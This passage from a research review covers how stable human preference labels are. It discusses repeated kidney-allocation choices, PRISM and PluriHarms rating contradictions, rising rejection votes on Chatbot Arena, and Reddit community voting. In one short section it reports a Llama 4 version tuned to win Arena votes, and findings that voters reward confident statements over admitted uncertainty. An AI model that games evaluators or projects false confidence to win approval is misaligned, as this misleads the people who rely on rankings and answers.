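| Steadier | Steadier | 147 | Used few features, and relied more on the most important one over time |
| Steadier | Less steady | 49 | Started with more features, then narrowed in the same way |
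| Less steady | Steadier | 55 | Weighed many features in every session |
| Less steady | Less steady | 153 | Weighed the most features and kept changing how much each one counted |

Dividing people at the midpoint puts about half of them on the unstable side whatever the data look like, so the group sizes don't show how common instability is. The measure behind the last row is a running total of how much a person's weights have changed, so it can only rise from session to session. The useful finding is that it rose more in this group than in the others.

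The narrowing in the two groups with steadier answers has at least two explanations. Tired participants may have saved effort by looking at one or two features, in which case their early answers are the better guide to what they think. Or people may have worked out what mattered to them over hundreds of decisions, in which case their later answers are the better guide. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which explanation is right from records of choices without information about people's reasons.

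Asking people for their reasons may not settle the question either. Participants who finished all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced their choices. These ratings matched their actual choices least well in the two groups with steadier answers, probably because people in those groups named more features than they used.

### How instability affects prediction

The researchers also trained models to predict each person's choices. For one approach, they trained a separate model on each person's answers, combining a small neural network with the Bradley-Terry formula. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were less steady on both measures than for people who were steadier on both. For another, they trained a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on everyone's answers together. This reduced the gap to 5 points, but the model did worse than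 the individual models for all four groups.

Random answers can also raise a model's error, even if a person's preferences haven't changed. A better test of change is whether error grows as the training data get older. The researchers trained a model for each person on one session and tested it on later ones. For people who were less steady on both measures, error rose significantly with the number of comparisons since training in three of four cases. In the fourth, the increase narrowly missed statistical significance.

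The error grew only slightly over time. For models trained on the first session, the regression implies that a tenfold increase in the number of comparisons since training adds about 3 points of error for the least steady group and about 1.4 points for the steadiest. The least steady group's error was already about 10 points higher at the start, so most of its disadvantage was there before the data aged. We would expect this if noise were the main cause and lasting change a lesser one.

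People who completed all five sessions took a little over eight days on average, so the study provides little evidence of whether answers change over months or years. The participants were lay people deciding about imaginary patients, and transplant doctors might give more consistent answers. Only 132 people finished all five sessions, and if those who left were less consistent, the true rate of instability is higher than 6–20%.

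### Contradictory ratings of chatbot answers and harmful requests

People also contradict themselves when they rate items one at a time. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two public datasets, but much of what they counted as inconsistency did not involve people changing their answers to a repeated question.

PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of their own conversations with chatbots, includes 683 cases where the same person rated replies to nearly identical prompts. In 136 of them, or 20%, the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In 70 of those 136, however, the chatbot had given different replies, which people may reasonably score differently. In 44 of the 136, the prompt, reply and AI model were all the same, and the scores still differed by an average of 35 points.

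The researchers sorted the 44 contradictory cases by likely cause. They classed 25 as "non-attitudes", meaning that the person had no real preference to report. All of these involved greetings, thanks or plain factual questions. Another 14 were preferences that people had put together on the spot. For example, one person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could see as balanced or as evasive. Four looked like mistakes, such as a score of 47 and then 1 for a reply that just repeated the prompt. The researchers judged the last case to be a real but unformed view. This sorting depends on their own sense of which replies anyone could have a preference about. Since they sorted only contradictory ratings, the counts don't show how common each cause is among ratings in general.

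The other dataset, PluriHarms, has 100 people's ratings of how harmful it would be to answer various requests. It contains no exact repeats, but the researchers found three pairs of requests that they judged to be the same apart from wording. In 17% of these comparisons, a person's two ratings were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Gaps this large occurred in 5% of comparisons for a pair of harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives and in 22–24% for the two technical pairs. These gaps are effects of wording and don't measure change over time.

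The paper's most striking results use a different measure again. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each person and theme

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the person's ratings within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of as many of their ratings picked at random}}$$

A ratio near 1 means that a person's ratings of privacy requests vary as much as a small random sample of that person's ratings. People with higher ratios gave lower harm ratings on average, with a correlation of −0.65, which is strong for data of this kind. The researchers conclude that unstable annotators are more permissive.

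But nobody rated anything twice for this measure. Suppose Dana gives 10 to a mild privacy request and 90 to a serious one, and her brother gives every privacy request about 80. Dana has the higher ratio and the lower average, though she might give the same ratings next month. The correlation could mean that permissive people are less stable, or that they distinguish more between mild and serious requests within a theme.

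A related claim is that removing inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. To test this, the researchers drew panels of five annotators and counted a request as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators, those with lower ratios, changed 17 verdicts, and drawing only from the other half changed 11. The 18.6% seems to combine both counts, since 28 of the dataset's 150 requests is just under 19%. Removing the inconsistent half changed only 17 verdicts, or about 11% of requests. Some of those changes would probably happen if a random half of the annotators were removed, because a five-person vote on a borderline request can easily go either way.

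Ghafouri and colleagues could not predict people's ratios well from their race, sex, age, education, income, politics, religion, social media use or psychological traits, though with 97 people in the analysis, they could have missed small effects. The theme of the request accounted for more than four times as much of the variation as the person did. If that holds for real repeats, checking which questions produce unstable answers will help developers more than screening annotators by background.

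### Do people have an opinion to report?

Survey researchers have argued since the 1960s about why people contradict themselves. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that Americans' answers to some policy questions poorly predicted their answers when asked again. He concluded that many had no settled attitude and answered because an interviewer had asked. Ghafouri and colleagues think the same happens with annotators, who usually have to pick an answer even if they have no preference.

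The main reply is that single questions measure opinions poorly. *The Strength of Issues* (Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder, 2008) averaged people's answers to many questions on the same broad area, such as moral issues or the government's role in the economy. The averages were much more stable than single answers, and including more questions made them more stable still. With enough questions, they could become nearly as stable as party loyalty, which is one of the most stable things that political surveys measure. The averages also predicted people's votes much better than single answers did, which would not have happened if people had been answering at random.

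Averaging works because errors in different directions cancel. Suppose people's underlying views don't change, but each answer contains so much error that a question correlates only 0.4 with itself a year later. If $k$ questions tap the same view and their errors are independent, the correlation between the two years' averages is

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

where $r$ is the correlation for one question. With ten questions this comes to 4 divided by 4.6, or 0.87.

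Averaging shows that people have a general leaning, but not that they have an opinion on each question. A voter may reliably favour lower public spending and still have no view on a particular farm subsidy. Averaging can also hide opinions that are real but unusual. Lauderdale and co-authors divide the variation in people's answers into views that fit a general ideology, stable views that don't, and instability. For chatbots, a stable view that doesn't fit could be that of someone who likes long answers about everything except cooking.

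The flip rate can't settle the dispute, because very different populations can have the same flip rate. It would be 18% if everyone departed from their usual answer one time in ten, or if 64% of people never changed their answer and 36% picked between two answers at random. Asking each person the same question many times can distinguish these populations.

The kidney data from Boerstler and colleagues allow a rough check of whether everyone is equally inconsistent, because people in their larger study saw each repeated pair up to 20 times. On the three divisive pairs, about 13% of answers went against the person's usual choice. If everyone had erred at that rate, only about 3 of the roughly 50 participants (6%) would give the same answer 20 times running. In fact, between 15 and 23 never changed their answer on a given pair, far too many for equal error rates. Most of the others still clearly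 favored one answer. For each pair, 20 to 25 of them gave their usual answer at least 80% of the time, and only 8 or 9 did so less than 70% of the time, as people answering at random usually would.

So on a hard case, perhaps one person in six had no detectable preference, and the rest had preferences of varying strength. Some of that sixth might have thought carefully and found the two patients equally deserving, because people who firmly believe it's a tie split their choices as evenly as people with no view.

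How preference labels should be handled depends on which side of the dispute is right. If Converse is right about a question, labels from people without a view contain no information about what people prefer. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer the first of two answers and the other 40% guess at random. The first answer then gets about 80% of the votes, which the reward model treats as a moderate preference among all annotators, even though everyone with a preference chose the same answer. Collecting more labels of the same kind won't correct this. If the guessers tend to pick whichever answer is longer or appears first, the model will also learn to favor those answers. The remedy is to offer a "no preference" option and stop asking people to rate greetings.

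If people change their answers mostly because of measurement error, as Ansolabehere and colleagues argue, a single label is weak evidence, but many labels together are useful. A person who picks an answer 75% of the time has a mild preference for it, and the Bradley-Terry model can represent that. A general reward model already averages over many people and many pairs. A model of one person's tastes has less data to average, so it needs many labels from that person on related questions.

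Throwing out every unstable label is a poor compromise. Boerstler and colleagues point out that close calls reveal the most about how a person weighs two considerations against each other, but are also where people waver most. A model trained only on clear-cut cases will have learned little that helps when a user asks about a close one.

### Do opinions settle over years?

Long-running surveys suggest that most adults' political opinions change less than their answers to single questions imply. *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint* (2015) used panel surveys from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s, combining several questions per issue to separate people's underlying positions from the quirks of particular questions. It found "a surprising degree of preference stability" in all three periods, among both more and less politically sophisticated people. This is evidence against the idea that only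 the well-informed have real opinions.

Kiley and Vaisey applied a three-interview test to a much wider range of attitudes and behaviour, and also found that most changes over four years didn't last. This could be because people have settled views but report them inconsistently. It could also be because some people have settled views and others guess, since neither group's answers would change for good. The result therefore tells us more about how fast preferences drift than about whether everyone has them.

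If people's tastes in chatbot answers are as settled as most of the attitudes in these surveys, an annotator's choice from two years ago predicts their next choice about as well as one from last week, so giving old preference labels less weight would waste information. Young adults are a partial exception, since lasting change was somewhat more common among them.

However, the comparison may not hold. Most of the survey questions are about subjects such as religion, public spending and family life, on which adults have had decades to form a view. People have used chatbots for only a few years, and chatbot answers keep improving. The retests described here lasted from three days to about two weeks, which is too short to show whether people's preferences among chatbot answers have settled.

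## Have people's judgments of AI answers become harsher?

Users of almost every popular chatbot have complained that it got worse after its release. Some of these complaints are accurate. The model behind ChatGPT, for example, behaved differently on several tasks in June 2023 than it had in March. But people would also complain if the chatbot had stayed the same and their standards had risen. Chen and colleagues separated the two explanations using votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare AI models. Between May 2023 and August 2024, voters became increasingly likely to reject both answers when neither model had changed. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, they still picked the stronger model about as often as before.

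### How Arena voting works

Visitors to Chatbot Arena type any prompt they like and get answers from two models, labeled only "Model A" and "Model B". They can keep chatting with both before voting that A is better, B is better, the two are tied, or both are bad. The models' names appear after the vote, so their reputations have little chance to influence it. LMSYS, a research organization, ran the site in this period. The site later became LMArena and took its current name, Arena, in January 2026.

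In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain that they asked the site's users to compare answers instead of scoring them because they couldn't expect so many different people to apply the same standard. They ranked the AI models with the Bradley-Terry model, fitting one score per AI model instead of one per answer. To check the votes, they had graduate students judge a sample of the same comparisons. The students didn't see the AI models' names and looked up facts where necessary. They agreed with the public 73–83% of the time and with each other 79–90%. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the gap to voters making mistakes and overlooking factual errors.

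Voters use the first three buttons to compare the two answers with each other, and "Both are bad" to judge both answers against their own standards. LMArena describes that option as the choice for answers that "aren't up to your standards". Researchers can therefore check whether people's standards changed while their choices between answers stayed the same.

### Votes on models that never changed

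Chen and colleagues started with a public log of 1.8 million votes and kept the 1,260,967 in which neither model could change. Some of these models were dated versions, such as gpt-4-0314, that companies promise not to alter, and the others were open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. The researchers dropped 23 names, such as claude-1, that could refer to different models at different times. For the remaining 2,231 pairs of models, the researchers used fixed effects to compare each pair only with itself over time.

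For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1% over the whole period.

The rise is visible without any statistical model. Fourteen pairs received at least 50 votes in both May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. The share rose in all fourteen, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

The direction of the change is clearer than its size over the whole period. About 92% of the votes date from 2024, and the typical vote concerned a pair that stayed on the site for only about two months. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes would have been an estimated 17.8 points higher in August 2024 than in May 2023, but that estimate relies on linking many short, overlapping records. Among the few pairs with votes spread over at least six months, the share rose more slowly, by 1.10 points a month.

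Meanwhile, the models on the site improved a lot. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet "both are bad" made up 19.4% of all votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. Voters' standards seem to have risen about as fast as the models improved.

### Why a higher standard can leave the ranking alone

Chen and colleagues describe a vote with a simple threshold model. Write $q_A$ and $q_B$ for how good the two answers seem to the voter, and $r$ for the lowest quality the voter will accept. The voter rejects both answers if

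$$\max(q_A, q_B) < r$$

and otherwise picks the better one. Suppose answer A seems worth 6 out of 10 and answer B worth 4. A voter with a threshold of 5 picks A. If the threshold rises to 7, the same voter clicks "both are bad" while still thinking that A is better.

A higher threshold should therefore turn wins into rejections, and the votes are consistent with this. The share of votes with a winner fell by 1.62 percentage points a month, while the share of ties barely changed.

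Under the threshold model, the stronger model may not keep winning the same share of the remaining votes, because that share depends on which comparisons drop out. Suppose the stronger model wins 66 of 99 votes, and then 15 of those votes turn into rejections. If 10 of the 15 had been its wins, it now has 56 of 84, which is still two-thirds. If all 15 had been its wins, it has 51 of 84, or 61%. The researchers expect a stable share on psychological grounds, because people can compare two answers in front of them without relying on a remembered standard.

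In 2024 the stronger model won about two-thirds of the votes that named a winner, with no upward or downward trend. Given the margin of error, that share could have risen or fallen by up to 1.9 points over the seven and a half months, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. Earlier, the stronger model's share had dropped to as much as 9.4 points below its May 2023 level before settling 4 to 6 points below it from December. The site had few votes and few models then, so the drop may only reflect the small sample. It could also mean that early voters became worse at telling the models apart. Either way, the good evidence for a stable ranking covers only 2024.

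A pooled share can also stay flat because changes within it cancel out, such as concise models gaining votes while wordy ones lose them.

### Could something other than the voters explain the rise?

More rejections could also come from harder prompts, changes in how companies ran the models, changes to the website, or a different set of voters. The researchers tested each explanation by repeating the analysis on votes it should affect less, or by adjusting for it.

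| Possible explanation | Votes or adjustment used | Monthly rise in "both are bad" (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | All votes on unchanged pairs | 1.71 |
| Harder prompts | Adjusted for language, code, mathematics and seven difficulty labels | 1.63 |
| Harder prompts | Easy English prompts with no follow-up | 1.30 |
| Models run differently | Dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions only | 1.41 |
| Models run differently | Models with steady answer lengths only | 1.16 |
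| Website changes | Adjusted for each period between 11 major page changes | 2.61 |
| Website changes | Adjusted for each period between all 56 page changes | 1.03 |
| Different voters | Same voter, over at least a month | 1.90 |
| Different voters | Same voter and same pair, over a month apart | 2.30 |
| Different voters | First votes only, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

A change in the prompts is the hardest explanation to rule out, because the log doesn't contain their text. An AI model labelled the prompts' difficulty by the same written criteria throughout, but those labels and the other recorded details of the conversations explain only about 2% of the variation in votes. If a complete description of the prompts would explain hardly any more than that, their unrecorded features would need to be 36 times as strongly related to the date as the recorded ones to account for the whole rise.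 If it would explain 10%, they would need to be only 2.7 times as strongly related. The closest available test to repeating the same questions used prompts that many people had sent. It found a similar rise, 1.61 points a month, but had too few votes to rule out no rise.

Changes in answer length are another reason for caution. Only 8 of the 40 models checked wrote answers of steady length. Answers from Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, grew by about 6% a month, even after adjusting for the opponent, the prompt's length and whether the prompt was in English. Since the model was fixed, either the requests or the way the site ran it must have changed. Among models with steady lengths, the rise in rejections was about a third smaller than in the full data. Those models also cover different months, so the difference may have another cause, but changes in voters' standards may not account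 for all of the 1.71 points.

Changes to the website explain less of the rise. The rejection rate changed by an average of 1.6 points, up or down, when the page changed substantially, and by the same amount on ordinary dates that the researchers picked for comparison. It changed more in the last week of the log, when traffic surged, but leaving that week out lowers the monthly rise only to 1.56 points.

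Individual voters became harsher over time, so a changing set of voters can't fully explain the trend. Among the 24,508 voters followed for at least a month, rejections of the same pairs rose by 1.90 points a month. Adjusting for how many votes each person had already cast reduces this to 1.50, so experience on the site may explain some of the increase. But newcomers had no such experience, and their first votes were also harsher the later they arrived. A newcomer in August 2024 was 11.6 points more likely to reject a given pair than a newcomer in May 2023.

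Both comparisons identify voters by network address. An office or a family can share an address, so some people are counted together as one voter. A returning voter on a new network is counted as a newcomer. Later newcomers may also have been more critical to begin with.

The cause of the harsher judgments is less clear. Chen and colleagues think that people judge an answer against all the AI answers they have seen, so that better models raise the standard for old ones. Meeting a strong model in one comparison did not make voters harsher in the next, which suggests that any such effect builds up slowly. But the log doesn't record what other AI models voters used. The average quality of the site's models rose in almost a straight line over time, so anything else that grew steadily would fit the votes just as well. Voters may also have kept the same threshold and become better at spotting errors.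 Arena's voters are self-selected, so the general public's standards may have risen more slowly or not at all.

### Removing the shift with unchanged models

Eighteen of the unchanged models had at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. Rejections rose significantly for 17 of them, and the average rise across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. Anyone tracking each model separately would have concluded that nearly all of them were getting worse.

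To correct for this, Chen and colleagues took one model at a time and measured each month's shift using only pairs that did not include that model. Subtracting this shift from the model's figures cut the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant rise, and one had a significant fall.

Most of the shift was therefore common to all the models. The correction would also remove a shift that came from harder prompts, so its success doesn't show that voters' standards were the cause.

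LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* explains that its leaderboard fixes the score of one old, unchanged model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1114 and measures the others relative to it. This makes scores from different dates easier to compare, but it can't show whether people's standards have risen.

### What happened after August 2024

People have rejected both answers less often in more recent Arena votes. *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (Gostev, 2026), a talk by a member of Arena's staff, looked at votes comparing the site's top 25 models. Voters chose "both are bad" 17–20% of the time before OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model (one that works through a problem before answering). That share fell to about 12% after the release and later to about 9%. On software questions from experts, it fell from 23.5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 13% in the first quarter of 2026.

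This doesn't contradict the earlier study, because Gostev's top 25 changed as better models came out. Standards may have kept rising while the models improved even faster, or standards may have levelled off. Rejections have sometimes gone up in particular fields, and Gostev thinks this is because users' expectations and prompts have both changed.

Answering this would require a new analysis of unchanged pairs, which LMArena's redesign in May 2025 makes harder. Visitors can now continue a conversation after voting, with two new models that both see the previous winner's answer. About 30% of votes in LMArena's data from April to July 2025 came from these later rounds, where Google's Gemini models won less often than in first rounds. A fair comparison with 2024 would have to use only first-round votes.

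### What kinds of answers win votes

Arena's voters tend to prefer long, heavily formatted answers. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, measured this by adding style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f z_f\Big)$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the two models' scores, $z_f$ is the difference between the answers on a style feature $f$, such as length, and $\gamma_f$ is how strongly that feature is associated with winning. Length mattered much more than headings, bold text or lists. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini dropped below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

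Voters also respond to tone. Arena found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. In 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that it had tuned to appeal to voters, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. That version ranked second, but users found that the public release lacked its expressive, emoji-filled style. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) also lists factual correctness and confident statements among the traits most often associated with winning, and reports that admitting uncertainty is associated with losing.

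It's hard to say how much of this is a taste for style, because better models may also write longer and better-organized answers. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, studied 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government. Bold text and a varied vocabulary were most consistently associated with winning. In an otherwise even contest, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text had about a 53% chance of winning, instead of 50%. The link was much weaker in conversations with follow-up questions. Adjusting for style and language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking, but the new ranking was no closer than the original to the models' results on tests of ability.

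If these tastes changed, side-by-side votes would change too. LMArena found the effects of style "fairly stable" in its 2025 data, which covers only about three months.

### Which training labels a rising standard affects

Changing standards most affect star ratings, thumbs-up buttons and accept-or-reject decisions, since each depends on what people expect at the time. Pooling these judgments across years can make old answers look better than they are. Arena's voters rejected answers about as often in May 2023 as in August 2024, so a reward model trained only on those verdicts would rate the two years' answers as equally good, even though the newer models would usually win a side-by-side comparison. A fixed rule such as "keep every answer with at least four stars" has the same problem.

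Side-by-side choices are safer, but the results still depend on how developers count rejections. In the ratings that Chen and colleagues calculated, a "both are bad" vote counts as half a win for each model. If the stronger model wins two-thirds of the votes that name a winner, and 64% of all votes name one, its overall score is 60.7%. If rejections rise and only 50% of votes name a winner, its score falls to 58.3%. Its lead on the leaderboard then shrinks from about 75 points to 58, even though nobody has changed their mind about which model is better.

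The choice of opponents also affects how lopsided the votes are. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same 1.8 million votes and found that people choose more decisively between closely related models than the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the votes that named a winner, compared with the 60.3% implied by their results against other models. One explanation is that closely related models share most of their features, so the few differences decide the vote. A developer who starts comparing each new model with its predecessor instead of with competitors could therefore see more lopsided votes even if people's preferences haven't changed.

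Chen and colleagues suggest asking people which answer in every pair is better and whether each answer is acceptable. The first question would show whether people's choices had changed, and the second whether their standards had.

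## How do the preferences of online political communities differ, and how do they change?

Votes on Reddit can be used to compare the preferences of different communities, unlike Chatbot Arena's votes, which come from a single pool of visitors. Reddit is divided into subreddits, topic-based communities with their own members, moderators and rules, where users vote each other's comments up or down. Researchers have turned these votes into preference data for many kinds of community, including partisan ones. Models predict the votes slightly better when the input identifies the community that cast them.

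There is less evidence on how these preferences change than on how they differ. Political discussion on Reddit moved sharply towards partisan communities in 2016, and newcomers account for a little over half of that shift. But nobody appears to have tested whether a single community's choices between similar answers have changed over the years.

### From votes to training pairs

A comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, plus one. Comparing two scores directly would be unfair, because a comment posted early in a discussion has more time to collect votes. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which has about 385,000 pairs from 18 subreddits, deals with this by using a simple rule. If one comment appeared later than another and still has the higher score, it counts as the preferred answer. If the earlier comment has the higher score, the two don't form a pair, because its head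 start could explain its lead. (One line of the dataset's documentation states the rule backwards, but the rest of the page and the data fields agree on this version.)

Suppose someone asks a political subreddit at 9:00 whether the city should make its buses free, and four people answer.

| Answer | Posted | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A: Yes, fares barely cover the cost of collecting them | 9:05 | 40 |
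| B: No, spend the money on more frequent buses | 9:30 | 90 |
| C: Only for people on low incomes | 11:00 | 60 |
| D: Try it for a year and count the passengers | 15:00 | 12 |

Four answers make six possible pairs, but only B over A and C over A meet the rule. B also outscored C and D, but those pairs don't count because B had been on the page longer. D may have scored low because it was a poor answer, or because it was posted when few people were still reading.

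Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024), in *COMPO*, used the same rule to build ComPRed, a dataset for comparing communities, but also required the preferred comment to have at least twice the other's score. B has 2.25 times A's score, but C has only 1.5 times A's score, so the thread yields one training pair, B over A.

The twofold requirement removes close contests. In studies that asked people to repeat their choices, they were least consistent on the close ones, so ComPRed's pairs are probably more reliable than Reddit votes in general. Other filters kept only questions in English and removed adult content, links, images and pinned comments. Kumar and colleagues also dropped comments by the person who asked the question, comments their authors later edited or deleted, and pairs in which one comment had more than five times as many sentences as the other. They took at most five pairs from each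 thread so that busy threads would not dominate.

The remaining data has 1,371,271 training pairs from 187 subreddits. Sixty-three of the subreddits are political, and they supply 242,485 of the pairs. Some focus on an ideology (r/Conservative), and others on an issue (r/gunpolitics), a country (r/ukpolitics) or a politician (r/SandersForPresident).

### How much the community's name adds

To find out whether communities vote differently, Kumar and colleagues trained two reward models from Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model from Meta. One was given only the question and the answer. The other was also given the subreddit's name, placed before the question. They checked how often each model gave the higher score to the comment that voters preferred.

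They also trained models to write answers, using DPO with and without the subreddit's name. GPT-4 judged which of two answers would get more upvotes in the subreddit. In a further test, they gave the model trained with the name a different subreddit's name, drawn at random from the same topic.

| Topic | Reward model's accuracy without the name | Accuracy with the name | Name-aware answers that beat answers from the model without names | Answers written for the wrong subreddit that beat answers for the right one |
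|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 63.4% | 64.2% | 59.7% | 41.2% |
| Gender and sexuality | 63.3% | 64.5% | 55.0% | 46.1% |
| History | 64.1% | 65.2% | 62.3% | 43.8% |
| Finance | 65.7% | 66.0% | 56.7% | 47.8% |
| Science | 66.1% | 66.2% | 55.6% | 44.2% |

In politics, giving the model the subreddit's name produced only eight more correct predictions per thousand pairs. The name made more difference to the written answers, and giving the model the wrong one did more harm in politics than in any other topic.

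People also preferred the name-aware answers, by 46.5% to 37.1%, with the rest ties. The largest gap was for r/Conservative, at 50.6% to 27.6%, or 44 judgments to 24, from three people judging 29 questions. Kumar and colleagues couldn't recruit enough members of each subreddit, so they looked for people who resembled them. Only 58% of the judges used the subreddit they were judging at least occasionally, and the others browsed it for five to ten minutes first. Like GPT-4, they were guessing how the community would vote. They could therefore prefer an answer that matches an outsider's idea of a conservative, even if r/Conservative's members would rate it poorly.

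Kumar and colleagues think the name often adds little because the question already reveals the community. A question about string theory, for example, probably comes from a physics subreddit. They trained a classifier to guess the subreddit from the question, and the name-aware model won slightly less often when the guess was easy. According to their regression, the name-aware model's odds of winning are only about 11% higher when the classifier gives the right subreddit a 1% chance than when it gives it a 90% chance.

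A more important reason may be that communities agree about most pairs. A clear answer will usually beat a careless one in any subreddit, and the subreddit's name can't help the model with those pairs. Suppose the name raises accuracy from 50% to 66% on pairs where communities disagree and has no effect on the rest. An overall gain of 0.8 points would then mean that communities disagree about one pair in twenty. The name also can't help the model predict votes that depended on luck.

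ComPRed can't show how often communities disagree, because each pair of answers comes from a single thread in a single subreddit. Members of r/Conservative never voted on the same answers as members of r/askliberal. The reward models offer only indirect evidence of disagreement, from votes on different answers to different questions.

*CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) tested whether general-purpose models can predict votes in a much wider range of communities, using 12,149 test items from 6,919 subreddits. In one task, a model reads a profile of the community, a post and about four comments, and picks the comment that the community preferred. The best of the 17 models, DeepSeek-V3, was right 40% of the time and GPT-4o 39%, while guessing would give about 25%. In another task, GPT-4o saw how the votes had split and picked the community from a list, and it was right 84% of the time.

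The two tasks aren't equally easy to guess, but the difference fits with the ComPRed results, since a post's topic may show who is voting but not how they will vote. Models were less accurate for small communities. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

### What an upvote measures

A higher score can mean that more people preferred a comment, but other things also affect it. For example, Reddit displays the score while people are still voting, and a high score attracts more upvotes. The Stanford dataset's creators warn that the preferences might have been different if people had voted independently. Their rule corrects for an early comment's head start but not for the influence of visible scores. In the bus thread, some of B's 90 points may have come from people who upvoted it because it was already popular.

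A net score also hides disagreement. Ten upvotes and five downvotes give the same score as 100 upvotes and 95 downvotes, so in training pairs, a comment that splits a community in half looks much like one that hardly anybody noticed. Lin and Wei had to estimate how votes were split, partly from the share of upvotes on the post above the comment. This could make a divisive comment under a popular post look less divisive than it was.

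Political communities also reward comments for taking their side. *Longitudinal Multi-Dimensional Analysis of India-Pakistan Conflict Discourse on Reddit (2019-2025)* (Khare, Shin and Singhal, 2026) covers 305,217 comments from ten subreddits. Six are organized around India, one around Pakistan, and three are for a general audience interested in world news or defence. GPT-5.2 labelled each comment's attitude to the two countries. The researchers then divided comments about security and military matters into four equal groups by score.

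| Community | Comments opposing India, lowest to highest scores | Comments opposing Pakistan, lowest to highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| India-aligned | 14.6% to 6.8% | 28.8% to 44.9% |
| r/pakistan | 24.0% to 44.0% | 25.1% to 8.1% |
| General audience | 19.6% to 3.9% | 19.7% to 46.9% |

This is strong evidence that communities reward different positions, but weaker evidence of which answers their members would find useful. Someone might upvote a comment to support their country in an argument, but want a neutral summary when they ask a chatbot about the same events. A reward model trained on these votes would learn to give higher scores to answers that support the community's side.

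Reddit voters also like humour. *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values* (Goyal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to suggest why popular comments in 80 subreddits might have done well. Humour was among the reasons in every subreddit in 2016 and in all but r/legaladvice in 2022. Two people who checked a sample found that 77% of GPT-4o's reasons applied to the comment. The researchers also used existing models to score comments for politeness, agreement and support. In most subreddits with a clear result, comments that scored higher on these qualities were less likely to be among the most popular.

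Moderators decide which comments stay up for people to vote on. After Khare and colleagues removed irrelevant threads and bots, 20% of the remaining comments had no text, mostly because moderators or Reddit had removed it. The share was 27% in r/pakistan and 17% in the India-aligned communities, and it was twice as high in 2025 as in 2019. A community that appears to dislike a certain kind of answer may have moderators who delete it. If moderation becomes stricter, the pairs of comments left to compare will change even if voters' preferences don't.

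Votes come from whoever reads the thread, including people from outside the community. During a crisis or an election, many more outsiders may turn up. The comments they choose between come mostly from a fairly small group. *Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities* (Machado, Pacheco and colleagues, 2025) found that 20% of the people who commented on Reddit in a typical month of 2021 wrote 84% of the comments, while about half wrote only one. Activity was more concentrated in larger subreddits. Reddit doesn't publish who voted, so it isn't clear whether votes are equally concentrated.

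### Changing one thing about a comment

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by comparing two versions of the same comment, as Park, Li and colleagues (2024) did with predicted votes in *ValueScope*. For each of 13 subreddits, they trained a model to predict a comment's score from its text, the post's title and the time. Given two real comments, these models picked the one with the higher score about 74% of the time.

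The researchers then had Llama 3 8B rewrite comments to be more or less formal, humorous, supportive and so on, without changing the content. In their example, "ty!" has a predicted score of 2 and "thank you" has a predicted score of 5. The three-point difference is the estimated reward for being more formal.

The three political communities studied, r/republican, r/democrats and r/libertarian, had broadly similar preferences about formality. All of them penalized very casual comments, and r/libertarian rewarded formal ones most. Training a model on the preferences of all three would therefore reward a fairly consistent tone but contradictory political positions.

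Park and colleagues also compared how strongly communities approved or disapproved of different styles in each half-year from 2019 to 2023. In r/republican and r/democrats, reactions to humour and supportiveness became much stronger around the 2020 presidential election, then weakened until 2023. The election had less effect on r/libertarian, where reactions to supportiveness grew over the whole period. Reactions that were strong but divided before 2021 tended to change more afterwards, although this explained at most 28% of the variation.

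This study is the closest anyone has come to measuring preference drift in political subreddits, but the votes on the rewritten comments were predicted by a model. Each subreddit had one model for the whole period, with the date as an input. People in different years didn't vote on the same comments, and the topics differed between half-years. Humour may gain a comment more votes during an election than in a quiet month, even if the community's sense of humour hasn't changed.

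### New members or changed minds?

A community's votes can change because its members change their minds or because different people join. The best evidence on political newcomers comes from *Quantifying social organization and political polarization in online platforms* (Waller and Anderson, 2020), which used 5.1 billion Reddit comments from 2005 to 2018 to place about 10,000 subreddits on a left-right scale.

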